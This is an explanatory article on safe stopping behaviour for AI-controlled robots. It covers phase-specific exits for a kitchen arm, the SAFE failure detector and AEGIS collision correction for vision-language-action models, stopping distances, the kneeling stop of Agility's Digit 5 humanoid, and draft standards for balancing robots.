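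Some fallbacks may already exist. PackML and ISA-88, two industrial standards for organizing machine operations and batch processes, define states such as "held" and "aborted", and engineers often choose valves that close when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check how much of the robot's work these fallbacks cover. He also treats withdrawn permission separately from faults and hazards, because a safe action can still be unauthorized.

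For the kitchen robot, the exits might look like this.

| Phase | Result of freezing | Better exit | What the controller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an empty gripper | Usually harmless | Hold still | The arm's joint positions |
| Carrying a plate | The plate may slip if the wait is long | Hold, then set down | Where there is a clear surface |
| Pouring hot water | The water keeps flowing | Turn the kettle upright, then set it down | The kettle's angle, then a clear surface |
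| Holding a pan over a flame | The pan overheats | Retreat from the flame, then set down | Where the flame and a heatproof surface are |
| Pressing on a hand | The pressure continues | Release the pressure and retreat | The force and its direction |

The robot can ask a person for help alongside any of these exits, but asking does not make the situation safe while the robot waits. In some phases the best exit is to finish the action. For example, a plate already halfway into a dish rack is safer fully inserted than left where it is.

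The robot arm's counterpart to a minimal risk condition is therefore a set of end states, one for each phase of the task. The best choice also depends on how soon someone can help. The rough formula for a stopped car's risk, $m + r\,t$, applies here too, where $m$ is the risk of the exit movement, $r$ is the risk per minute afterward, and $t$ is the number of minutes until help arrives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding the pan over the flame adds 1 unit of risk per minute, while moving it to the counter adds 5 units at once and nothing afterward. Holding is better only if someone arrives within 5 minutes. Hot oil becomes more dangerous with time, so the real break-even point would probably come sooner.

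The value of $m$ depends on why the robot is stopping. If a user has canceled the task, the cameras and the model are presumably working, and a long movement to the counter may be quite safe. If the robot is stopping because it may have misread the scene, the same movement relies on perception that could be wrong, as it was in the Cruise crash.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing authorization at random moments and comparing the robot's behavior with the approved plan. Random tests can easily miss short phases. If a task lasts 60 seconds and the pour takes 2 of them, each test has a 1 in 30 chance of interrupting the pour, and a tester would need 89 tests for a 95% chance of interrupting it at least once. It therefore makes sense to add tests aimed at each dangerous phase. Gill-Lakhowal also wants companies to record how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors and who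 approved each exit.

### SAFE, a trigger inside the model

A fallback is useful only if something triggers it in time. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector of the same name for VLA models. When the detector's failure score gets too high, the robot can stop, backtrack or ask for help.

SAFE uses the model's internal features, the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Each time the model plans a new chunk of actions, SAFE takes the features from the last layer, just before the model converts them into actions. It combines them into a single vector $e_t$. A small network $g$ then reduces this vector to one number, which a sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes to between 0 and 1. In the simpler of two versions, the failure score is the running total

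$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

To train the detector, the researchers ran VLA models on various tasks and labeled each run as a success or a failure. They did not need to mark the point at which a failed run went wrong. Training raises the detector's scores for failed runs and lowers its scores for successful ones.

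The method relies on failures in different tasks producing similar features inside the model. In one simulated benchmark, the features from failed runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. When a robot dropped a pot partway through a task, the features moved into this "failure zone". On a real robot with more varied tasks, the researchers did not see such a clear separation.

They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that bases the threshold on past results without assuming a particular distribution. They took successful runs that SAFE had not trained on and calculated the average score $\mu_t$ at each step. They then added a margin $h_t$, so the threshold is

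$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t.$$

The margin is wide enough that a new successful run has at most a chosen probability $\alpha$ of ever crossing the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.15$, no more than 15% of successful runs should set off a false alarm.

That guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, and runs of a new task may not. In tests on unseen tasks, SAFE produced more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows in three of five experimental setups. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a robot that takes open-ended instructions.

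### How well it works on new tasks

The table shows how well the scores separated failed runs from successful ones. A value of 100 means every failed run scored higher than every successful one, and 50 is no better than guessing. The last row shows results for a simpler method that compares the features with stored examples of success and failure.

| Method | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
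|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running total | 81 | 78 | 87 | 64 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 82 | 77 | 77 | 59 |
| Distance to stored examples | 81 | 70 | 80 | 60 |

The real-robot test used 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or placing a lid on a pot, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. In each repetition, three randomly chosen tasks served as the new ones. A score of 64 means that SAFE would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run 64% of the time. On new tasks, SAFE scored about 4 points higher than the simpler method, a difference smaller than the typical variation between repetitions.

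SAFE did clearly better than measures of the model's own confidence. Four measures based on the probabilities the model gave its actions scored between 46 and 54 on new real-robot tasks, which is close to guessing. This suggests that confidence thresholds like those in the highway chauffeur's design may work poorly for a VLA model.

In simulation, SAFE detected many failures before a human reviewer thought someone should intervene. With one model, π0-FAST, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. A warning at that point is especially useful because the robot is not yet holding anything and can simply ask for help. But such an early warning probably reflects a difficult starting scene, since little has happened yet.

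The comparison also somewhat favors the detector, because reviewers waited a few seconds before marking a stuck robot as failed, in case it recovered. In two failed real-robot runs shown in the paper, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Once the object has slipped, it is too late to choose a fallback.

SAFE predicts task failure, not danger, so it might not raise an alarm when the robot puts a hot pan on a low shelf. To use SAFE as a safety trigger, a developer would have to label the training runs for danger as well as success.

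SAFE also depends on the model it monitors. If the VLA model fails to detect a clear glass, its features may look like those of a normal run. A new version of the model has different features, so the developer would have to collect new runs and retrain the detector. Training takes less than a minute, but the real-robot experiment required 780 runs.

### Most alarms may be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that 2% of a robot's episodes are hazardous, and that a detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 1,000 episodes, 20 are hazardous and the detector catches 18. It also raises 98 false alarms in the remaining 980. The share of alarms that are correct is

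$$\frac{18}{18 + 98} \approx 16\%.$$

A robot that performs 50 tasks a day would raise about six alarms daily, about five of them false, and would miss one hazardous episode every ten days. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% with no drop in the detection rate.

These invented figures are better than what SAFE achieved on new tasks with the real robot. A detector with a fixed threshold can reach 90% detection and 10% false alarms only if it scores at least 81 on the table's scale. A score of 64 would be consistent with a detector that catches 38% of hazards at the same false alarm rate, and only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

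A detector that raises false alarms can still be useful, but the false alarms limit what the robot should do in response. With 98 false alarms for every 18 correct ones, responding is worthwhile on average if the harm it prevents is more than about 5.4 times the harm an unnecessary response causes. Pausing with an empty gripper easily meets this condition because it delays the task by only a few seconds, but responding by carrying a pan of hot oil across the kitchen may not.

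The robot could therefore respond in stages. After an alarm, it might slow down, look again from another angle, and begin the full exit only if the second look confirms the problem. This works while the arm is reaching for a plate. But in the tea example, the robot has two seconds before the cup overflows, so it should turn the kettle upright at the first alarm. This small movement does little harm if the alarm was false.

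### How far the hand travels before it stops

The arm keeps moving while the system detects the problem and while it brakes. If the hand moves at speed $v$, detection takes $t_d$ and even braking takes $t_b$, the distance is

$$d = v\,t_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v\,t_b.$$

At 0.5 m/s, with 0.5 s for detection and 0.25 s for braking, the hand travels 25 cm before it starts to brake and about 6 cm while braking, or about 31 cm in total. That is enough to cross a place setting and hit whatever is behind it. Halving the detection time would shorten the distance by 12.5 cm, compared with only about 3 cm for halving the braking time.

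A half-second delay is plausible for a detector inside a VLA model. SAFE's calculation takes less than a millisecond, but it gets new features only when the model makes a new plan. If the robot carries out half a second of movement from each plan, the detector can't pick up a problem that arises just after planning until almost half a second later. Detectors that compare several possible plans are slower still. Generating ten plans instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues warn that such delays can make a correct safety decision useless.

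A slower arm needs less space to stop. DGUV mentions a monitored limit of 0.25 m/s while a person is setting up the robot. At that speed, with the same braking force and detection time, the hand would travel about 14 cm before stopping. To stop within 5 cm, it would have to move at less than 0.1 m/s. A force sensor that reacts in 10 milliseconds would shorten the stopping distance at 0.5 m/s to about 7 cm, but the sensor responds only once the arm has touched something.

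### AEGIS corrects the movement instead of stopping it

A robot can avoid some dangers without abandoning its task. If a milk carton stands between the gripper and a bowl, the arm can go around it. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer called AEGIS that adjusts a VLA model's commands to avoid collisions with such obstacles.

AEGIS first uses a vision-language model to name the one object most likely to be in the way, based on the instruction and a camera image. A second network finds that object in the image. Depth cameras at the front and back measure the object's shape, and the software encloses the object in one ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) and the gripper in another.

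The correction uses a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive as long as the system is safe. Here $h$ is based on the gap between the two ellipsoids. At each step, AEGIS chooses the command $u$ closest to the model's own command $u_{\text{vla}}$ that keeps the gap from closing too fast:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -10\,h.$$

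The symbol $\dot h$ is the rate at which the gap changes. When the gap is 5 cm, it may shrink at no more than 0.5 m/s, and at 1 cm, no more than 0.1 m/s. The permitted speed falls to zero as the gap closes, so the ellipsoids never touch. If the command already meets the condition, AEGIS leaves it unchanged. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, much less than the model needs to plan.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with the model π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes, each with an added obstacle. They report improvements of 59.16 and 17.25 percentage points, which they write as percentages.

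| | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes without a collision | 18.69% | 77.85% | 59.16 points |
| Tasks completed | 50.88% | 68.13% | 17.25 points |

The robot avoided collisions about four times as often and completed about a third more tasks. Safety and success improved together partly because objects the robot knocked over often blocked its target. In the longest tasks, success rose less, from 35.75% to 43.75%, even though collision avoidance rose from 12.75% to 79.63%.

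The robot still hit the obstacle in about 22% of episodes, despite a proof that the gripper cannot collide. The proof assumes that the ellipsoids fully enclose the real gripper and obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in choosing, locating or measuring the obstacle, and to parts of the arm that the ellipsoid does not cover. In the runs they plotted, $h$ stayed positive throughout, but $h$ measures the gap between the modeled shapes. If the model has the wrong obstacle, $h$ can stay positive while the arm knocks over a glass. This is a performance insufficiency in ISO's sense, because the correction itself works as designed.

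A correction can also cause new problems by pushing the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA model's training. Hu and colleagues saw robots avoid the obstacle, then behave erratically and fail to return to the task. A robot with AEGIS would still need a fallback for such cases.

The test was also easier than working in a kitchen. The gripper could not rotate, the obstacles did not move by themselves, and AEGIS considered only one obstacle at a time. It had no constraint for keeping a kettle upright or a hot pan away from a child. Developers could add such constraints, but each one would need its own measurements.

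### Can a simpler controller carry out the exit?

Industrial robots already separate task control from safety control. According to DGUV, the program that runs a robot's production task does not normally meet the requirements for safety functions, so an independent system has to supervise it. That system usually has two channels that check each other, so a single fault cannot disable the safety function, according to Universal Robots. The system can limit the robot's speed, range and force, and monitor a stop.

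A VLA model could replace the production program, with a safety controller above it. The controller's two channels protect against broken parts, but if both contain the rule "lock the joints", both will freeze the arm in the middle of a pour. The controller also has to detect which phase of the task the robot is in, and it should not have to rely entirely on the model for this.

Simple sensors can provide much of that information. A force sensor in the wrist can detect that the gripper is carrying something heavy or pressing against something. Joint sensors give the gripper's angle, and a temperature sensor could detect a hot pan. With these measurements, a small controller could hold the arm still, turn a kettle upright or reduce pressure on a hand without interpreting a camera image. It would still need a way to distinguish a kettle from a box, such as a record made when the robot picked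 up the object.

Retreating and setting things down are harder because the robot needs free space. The controller could reverse the arm's last movements, since that path was clear a moment ago, but a person may have stepped into it. To set down a pan, the robot needs a heatproof surface that is still empty. It could find and check this surface before it picks up the pan, when there is no emergency. The exit controller would then only have to confirm that the surface is still free, for instance with a depth sensor. If the robot could not find a suitable surface, it would not start the task. Kröger and Brettin similarly suggest that cars should drive only where they can stop at an acceptable risk.

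Independent cameras could help with the rest. Nvidia's Halos for Robotics includes software that uses external cameras and AI agents to control robots' behavior in industrial settings, according to the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation. Nvidia says the wider view covers areas a robot's own sensors might miss. A ceiling camera would also see a glass from a different angle, so it might detect the glass when glare hides it from the robot. But it would have trouble with the same darkness or steam, and software trained on similar images might make similar mistakes. Such cameras are also easier to install in a factory than in a home kitchen, where the family may not want to be filmed.

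Developers can also change the equipment so that fewer phases need a special fallback. A kettle with a spring-loaded spout would stop pouring when the gripper released its lever, like an industrial valve that closes when power fails. A stove could turn itself off when the robot raises an alarm. Freezing would then be reasonable in both cases, and the safety controller would not have to find a place for the pan before the oil caught fire.

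## Walking robots, which fall when their power is cut

Cutting the power, the oldest way to make a robot safe, works for an arm bolted to the floor because brakes lock its joints. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on someone nearby. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance until it reaches a position it can hold without its motors.

### Why a standing robot has no safe off switch

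A rigid object stays upright as long as its center of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, uses this idea to classify robots by how they move. A typical wheeled robot is statically stable, so it stays upright when its power is off. A walking robot's support polygon can be as small as the sole of one foot, and it moves as the robot takes steps. Even with both feet on the floor, the robot's knees may fold without power.

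A rough model shows how quickly a fall develops. The average humanoid in the IEEE study is 1.63 m tall and weighs 66 kg. If it falls like a uniform rigid rod of length $L$ pivoting at its feet, a small lean $\theta$ grows according to

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2L}\,\theta,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Once the fall is under way, the lean doubles about every quarter of a second. A robot that loses power while leaning by 5 degrees hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. If its knees give way, it collapses sooner.

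The energy of the fall is the robot's weight times the height of its center of mass, which for a uniform rod is half its length:

$$E = mg\,\frac{L}{2} = 66 \times 9.81 \times 0.815 \approx 530 \text{ joules}.$$

The top of the rod lands at about 25 km/h. By comparison, a 10 kg arm moving at 0.5 m/s has only 1.25 joules of kinetic energy. A person under the robot would not absorb all 530 joules, and a robot that crumples would land more slowly. But almost all humanoids have a hard shell, and Prather and Keller warn that a falling one could trap a toddler or an older person. The robot could hit anyone within about 1.6 m of its feet.

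### Digit's controlled stop

Digit, a two-legged robot from the US company Agility Robotics, moves plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the way Digit is stopped. The third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard, because a communication problem between the controller and the robot made Digit fall.

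The next version of Digit had a safety controller on board, a small industrial computer that intervenes if the main control system has a software error or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on during an emergency stop long enough for Digit to stop without falling, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. People can trigger the stop with a button on the robot or on a handheld pendant, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported.

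The safety controller meets Performance Level d, according to The Robot Report. This is the second-highest of five levels in ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems. It corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This functional safety rating does not cover whether a camera recognizes a person in dark clothing.

A controlled stop also needs working motors, a charged battery and accurate balance sensors. If a knee motor fails mid-step, the safety controller can order a stop, but the robot may fall anyway. If the timer that cuts power at the end of a category 1 stop runs out while the robot is on one foot, the robot falls. But a longer timer keeps a malfunctioning robot powered for longer, when it may be pressing someone against a shelf.

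Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby. It kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

### What Digit 5 does when someone approaches

Agility presented the fifth generation of its humanoid robot on September 15, 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling is one of three responses listed in the company's press release: "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, 2026). The robot also gives visual and sound signals before it moves (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

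The robot's software detects people by combining data from several kinds of sensors, including vision, and runs on Nvidia's IGX Thor, a computing platform with built-in safety functions. Agility Robotics calls its goal "cooperative safety", meaning the robot shares a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. This is more modest than letting a robot hand tools to people or help them out of bed.

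The company is also adding safety equipment outside the robot through a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies a pendant for stopping a robot and systems that help it detect people beyond the reach of its own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

The human detection system still needs certification. Nvidia says that the two companies will use Nvidia's inspection laboratory to check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, before final certification by a third party. The third party's judgment will matter more than the laboratory's, because Nvidia also supplies the computer under inspection. TR 5469 sets no requirements, so checking Digit against it cannot establish that the detector misses few enough people.

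An earlier Digit passed what Agility Robotics called an "OSHA-recognized" safety field inspection in November 2025. That model still had to work behind barriers, so the inspection is not evidence that kneeling near people is safe. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Agility was still developing Digit 5 in November 2026 and planned to ship it in 2027.

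### Kneeling as a minimal risk maneuver

Kneeling lowers the robot's center of mass and gives it a larger area of support. If the robot can hold the pose with its motors off, it is both stopped and stable, as SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition requires. A robot that stands still has also stopped, but it stays upright only while its balance control works. Kneeling instead of standing still is therefore like pulling a car onto the shoulder instead of stopping in its lane.

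Agility's account gives no times or distances for the maneuver, but a simple formula shows which of them matter. Suppose a person and a robot are walking toward each other at speeds $v_p$ and $v_r$. The robot needs a time $t_d$ to detect the person, $t_s$ to stop walking and $t_k$ to kneel. If a falling robot can reach a distance $r$, it has to detect the person from at least

$$D = v_p\,(t_d + t_s + t_k) + v_r\,t_d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,t_s + r$$

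to finish kneeling before the person comes within reach of a fall.

Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot approaches at 1 m/s. With 0.3 seconds for detection, 0.7 for stopping, 1.5 for kneeling and a reach of 1.6 m, the required separation is about 6.3 m. The person covers 4 m of this, so stopping and kneeling faster would help more than approaching more slowly. If the robot stopped without kneeling, it would need only 3.9 m, but it would still be upright when the person arrived.

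A person who comes around a corner 3 m away would be within reach almost two seconds before the robot finished kneeling. Sensors outside the robot could help, because a wall camera can cover both sides of a corner. Otherwise the robot would have to slow down at corners or avoid them.

**Kneeling or standing still.** The movement itself can fail. With invented numbers, suppose that a robot standing still falls once per 1,000 hours and that one in 10,000 attempts to kneel ends in a fall. Kneeling then carries as much risk of a fall as standing for

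$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000 \text{ hours} = 0.1 \text{ hours},$$

or 6 minutes. For someone who walks past in five seconds, the robot would do better to stand still. But if people nearby bump into it and make a fall 100 times as likely, the break-even time drops to 3.6 seconds. The comparison treats all falls as equally harmful, although a robot that is already halfway down has less energy. Having several responses therefore makes sense, provided the robot can tell a passerby from someone who has come to work beside it.

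Digit 5 can carry 50 pounds (23 kg). If a 66 kg robot holds that load 40 cm in front of its feet, the combined center of mass moves forward by about 10 cm. On a foot 25 cm long, that is almost at the toes, so the robot has to lean back. If it then drops the load, it must straighten up at once or fall backward. Setting the load down before kneeling avoids this but takes longer, so the robot has to detect people from farther away. Pearl also mentions a reach of 7.2 feet. A 23 kg bin falling from that height would land with about 500 joules of energy, nearly as much as the falling robot.

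**Stairs and floor space.** A step may be too narrow for the robot's shins, and a robot that kneels near the edge could roll down. The robot would do better to continue to the next landing or hold a handrail, if it can grip one. A simpler solution is to keep the robot off stairs whenever people may be on them. On a flat floor, the space under the robot also has to be clear. A worker crouching to free a jammed conveyor could be where the robot's knees come down, and is harder to recognize than someone walking upright.

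A robot that has not detected someone may walk or turn into that person and lose its balance, so a missed detection can cause a fall. If 150 robots each encounter 200 people per shift and the detector misses one person in 1,000, the fleet misses 30 people per shift. If each of them spends 5 seconds within reach of a robot that falls at random once per 1,000 hours, a random fall happens near an undetected person about once in 24,000 shifts. If one in 100 missed people collides with a robot, and one collision in ten topples it, a fall caused by a collision happens about once in 33 shifts. An estimate that counts only random falls therefore understates how much the detector's performance matters.

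If a robot kneels every ten minutes because it mistakes a coat on a hook for a person, and loses 20 seconds each time, it loses 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A warehouse could tolerate that, although managers might ask for a less sensitive detector. Correct detections can cause a larger problem. In a fire evacuation, dozens of people walk past the robots at once, and a row of kneeling robots could block the aisle. The robots would be working as designed, as were the robotaxis that waited at dark traffic lights.

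The robot also has to stand up again, and by then a person may be leaning over it to see what is wrong. Koopman's rule that a car should know where every vulnerable person nearby is before it moves also applies to the robot. A signal before it rises gives people time to step back, but does not help someone whose sleeve has caught on it.

Kneeling may also affect how people behave. Prather and Keller warn that a lifelike form encourages people to trust a robot too much. Workers who have often watched Digit kneel may stop keeping their distance, which would make a missed detection more dangerous.

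### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for these machines. According to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard covers robots with any number of legs, wheels or arms that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft deals with all significant hazards during intended use and during misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

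It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover homes or shops open to customers. It also excludes robots that a person steers, rides or wears, and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A planned Part 2 will cover how companies integrate the robots into applications. Both parts are needed for a robot that kneels, because the safe detection distance depends on the building's aisles and corners as well as on the robot.

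In June 2026 the draft was at stage 30.20, when committee members comment on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in mid-2028, later than Agility plans to ship Digit 5. The European standards organizations have also begun a project to adopt the text, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

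ISO's general draft for industrial mobile robots excludes actively balanced ones, so the new standard fills a gap. Agility, one of the companies helping to write it, has useful experience with falls but also a commercial interest in what the standard requires.

Novanta says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. One company could make its robot kneel, and another could build a robot with a wide, stable base. But an outcome such as "the robot must not injure anyone when it loses its balance" is useful only if laboratories can test whether a robot meets it.

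Tests were a main concern of the IEEE study group. Prather and Keller call stability the "critical bottleneck" and the area that most urgently needs performance metrics and safety validation. Most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable by itself, and Prather and Keller argue that extending them will not be enough. They propose that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. In a separate presentation, *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather says that the report calls for new tests of both stability and fall behavior. A robot that rarely falls may still fall in a very dangerous way, so one test might measure how hard a push it can withstand, and another where it lands and with how much force when the push is too hard.

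*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety, including ways to handle falls, while fewer address standards. It also found that key standards lag behind the technology.

China may produce binding rules for humanoids in more settings than ISO 25785-1 covers. On December 2, 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on humanoid ethics and others on mechanical and electrical safety, according to the Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The ethics standard is planned in response to the spread of humanoids into settings such as home care and childcare, which ISO 25785-1 leaves out. The standards are still only planned, so manufacturers do not yet have limits on falling to design to.

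### What certification would establish

Agility's case for letting its robots work near people is partly economic. In the Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal, its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. The company proposes to move gradually from factories to hospitals and shops, and eventually to homes, collecting evidence at each step. It wants developers to measure how well safety-related AI performs, identify the causes of its failures and keep monitoring it after deployment.

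There is also a good technical argument for this approach. Detecting people is a much narrower function than everything a general-purpose robot might do, so engineers can limit how many people the detector may miss, as they did for the SMIRK braking system, and test it against that limit. A separate safety controller can then trigger a stop regardless of the output of the model that runs the robot's task. A developer could replace that model and keep the evidence about the detector, as long as the new model does not make the robot move faster or carry its loads differently.

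The opposing view is that a certified stop covers only the hazards that stopping can prevent. If a learned model puts a heavy bin too close to the edge of a shelf, the bin may later fall on someone even though the human detector and the kneeling worked perfectly. The certificate also does not show how often the model will bring the robot into situations where it has to stop, or whether the robot will be holding something dangerous when it stops.

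There is not yet enough operating experience to settle the matter. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours with Digit. Even if no dangerous events occurred in that time, the upper bound on their rate would be about one per 22,000 hours. The hours also come from earlier robots working behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about robots that people can walk among freely.

The objection is manageable for a robot that moves standard bins in a warehouse with trained staff. The operator can test the few tasks the model has to do, put lips on the shelves and ban dangerous loads. A certified detector and a reliable way to kneel would then address much of the remaining danger. In a home, the same certificate would cover a much smaller share of the hazards. For example, a robot holding a pan of hot oil might kneel correctly when a child runs into the kitchen, but the oil could still burn the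 child.
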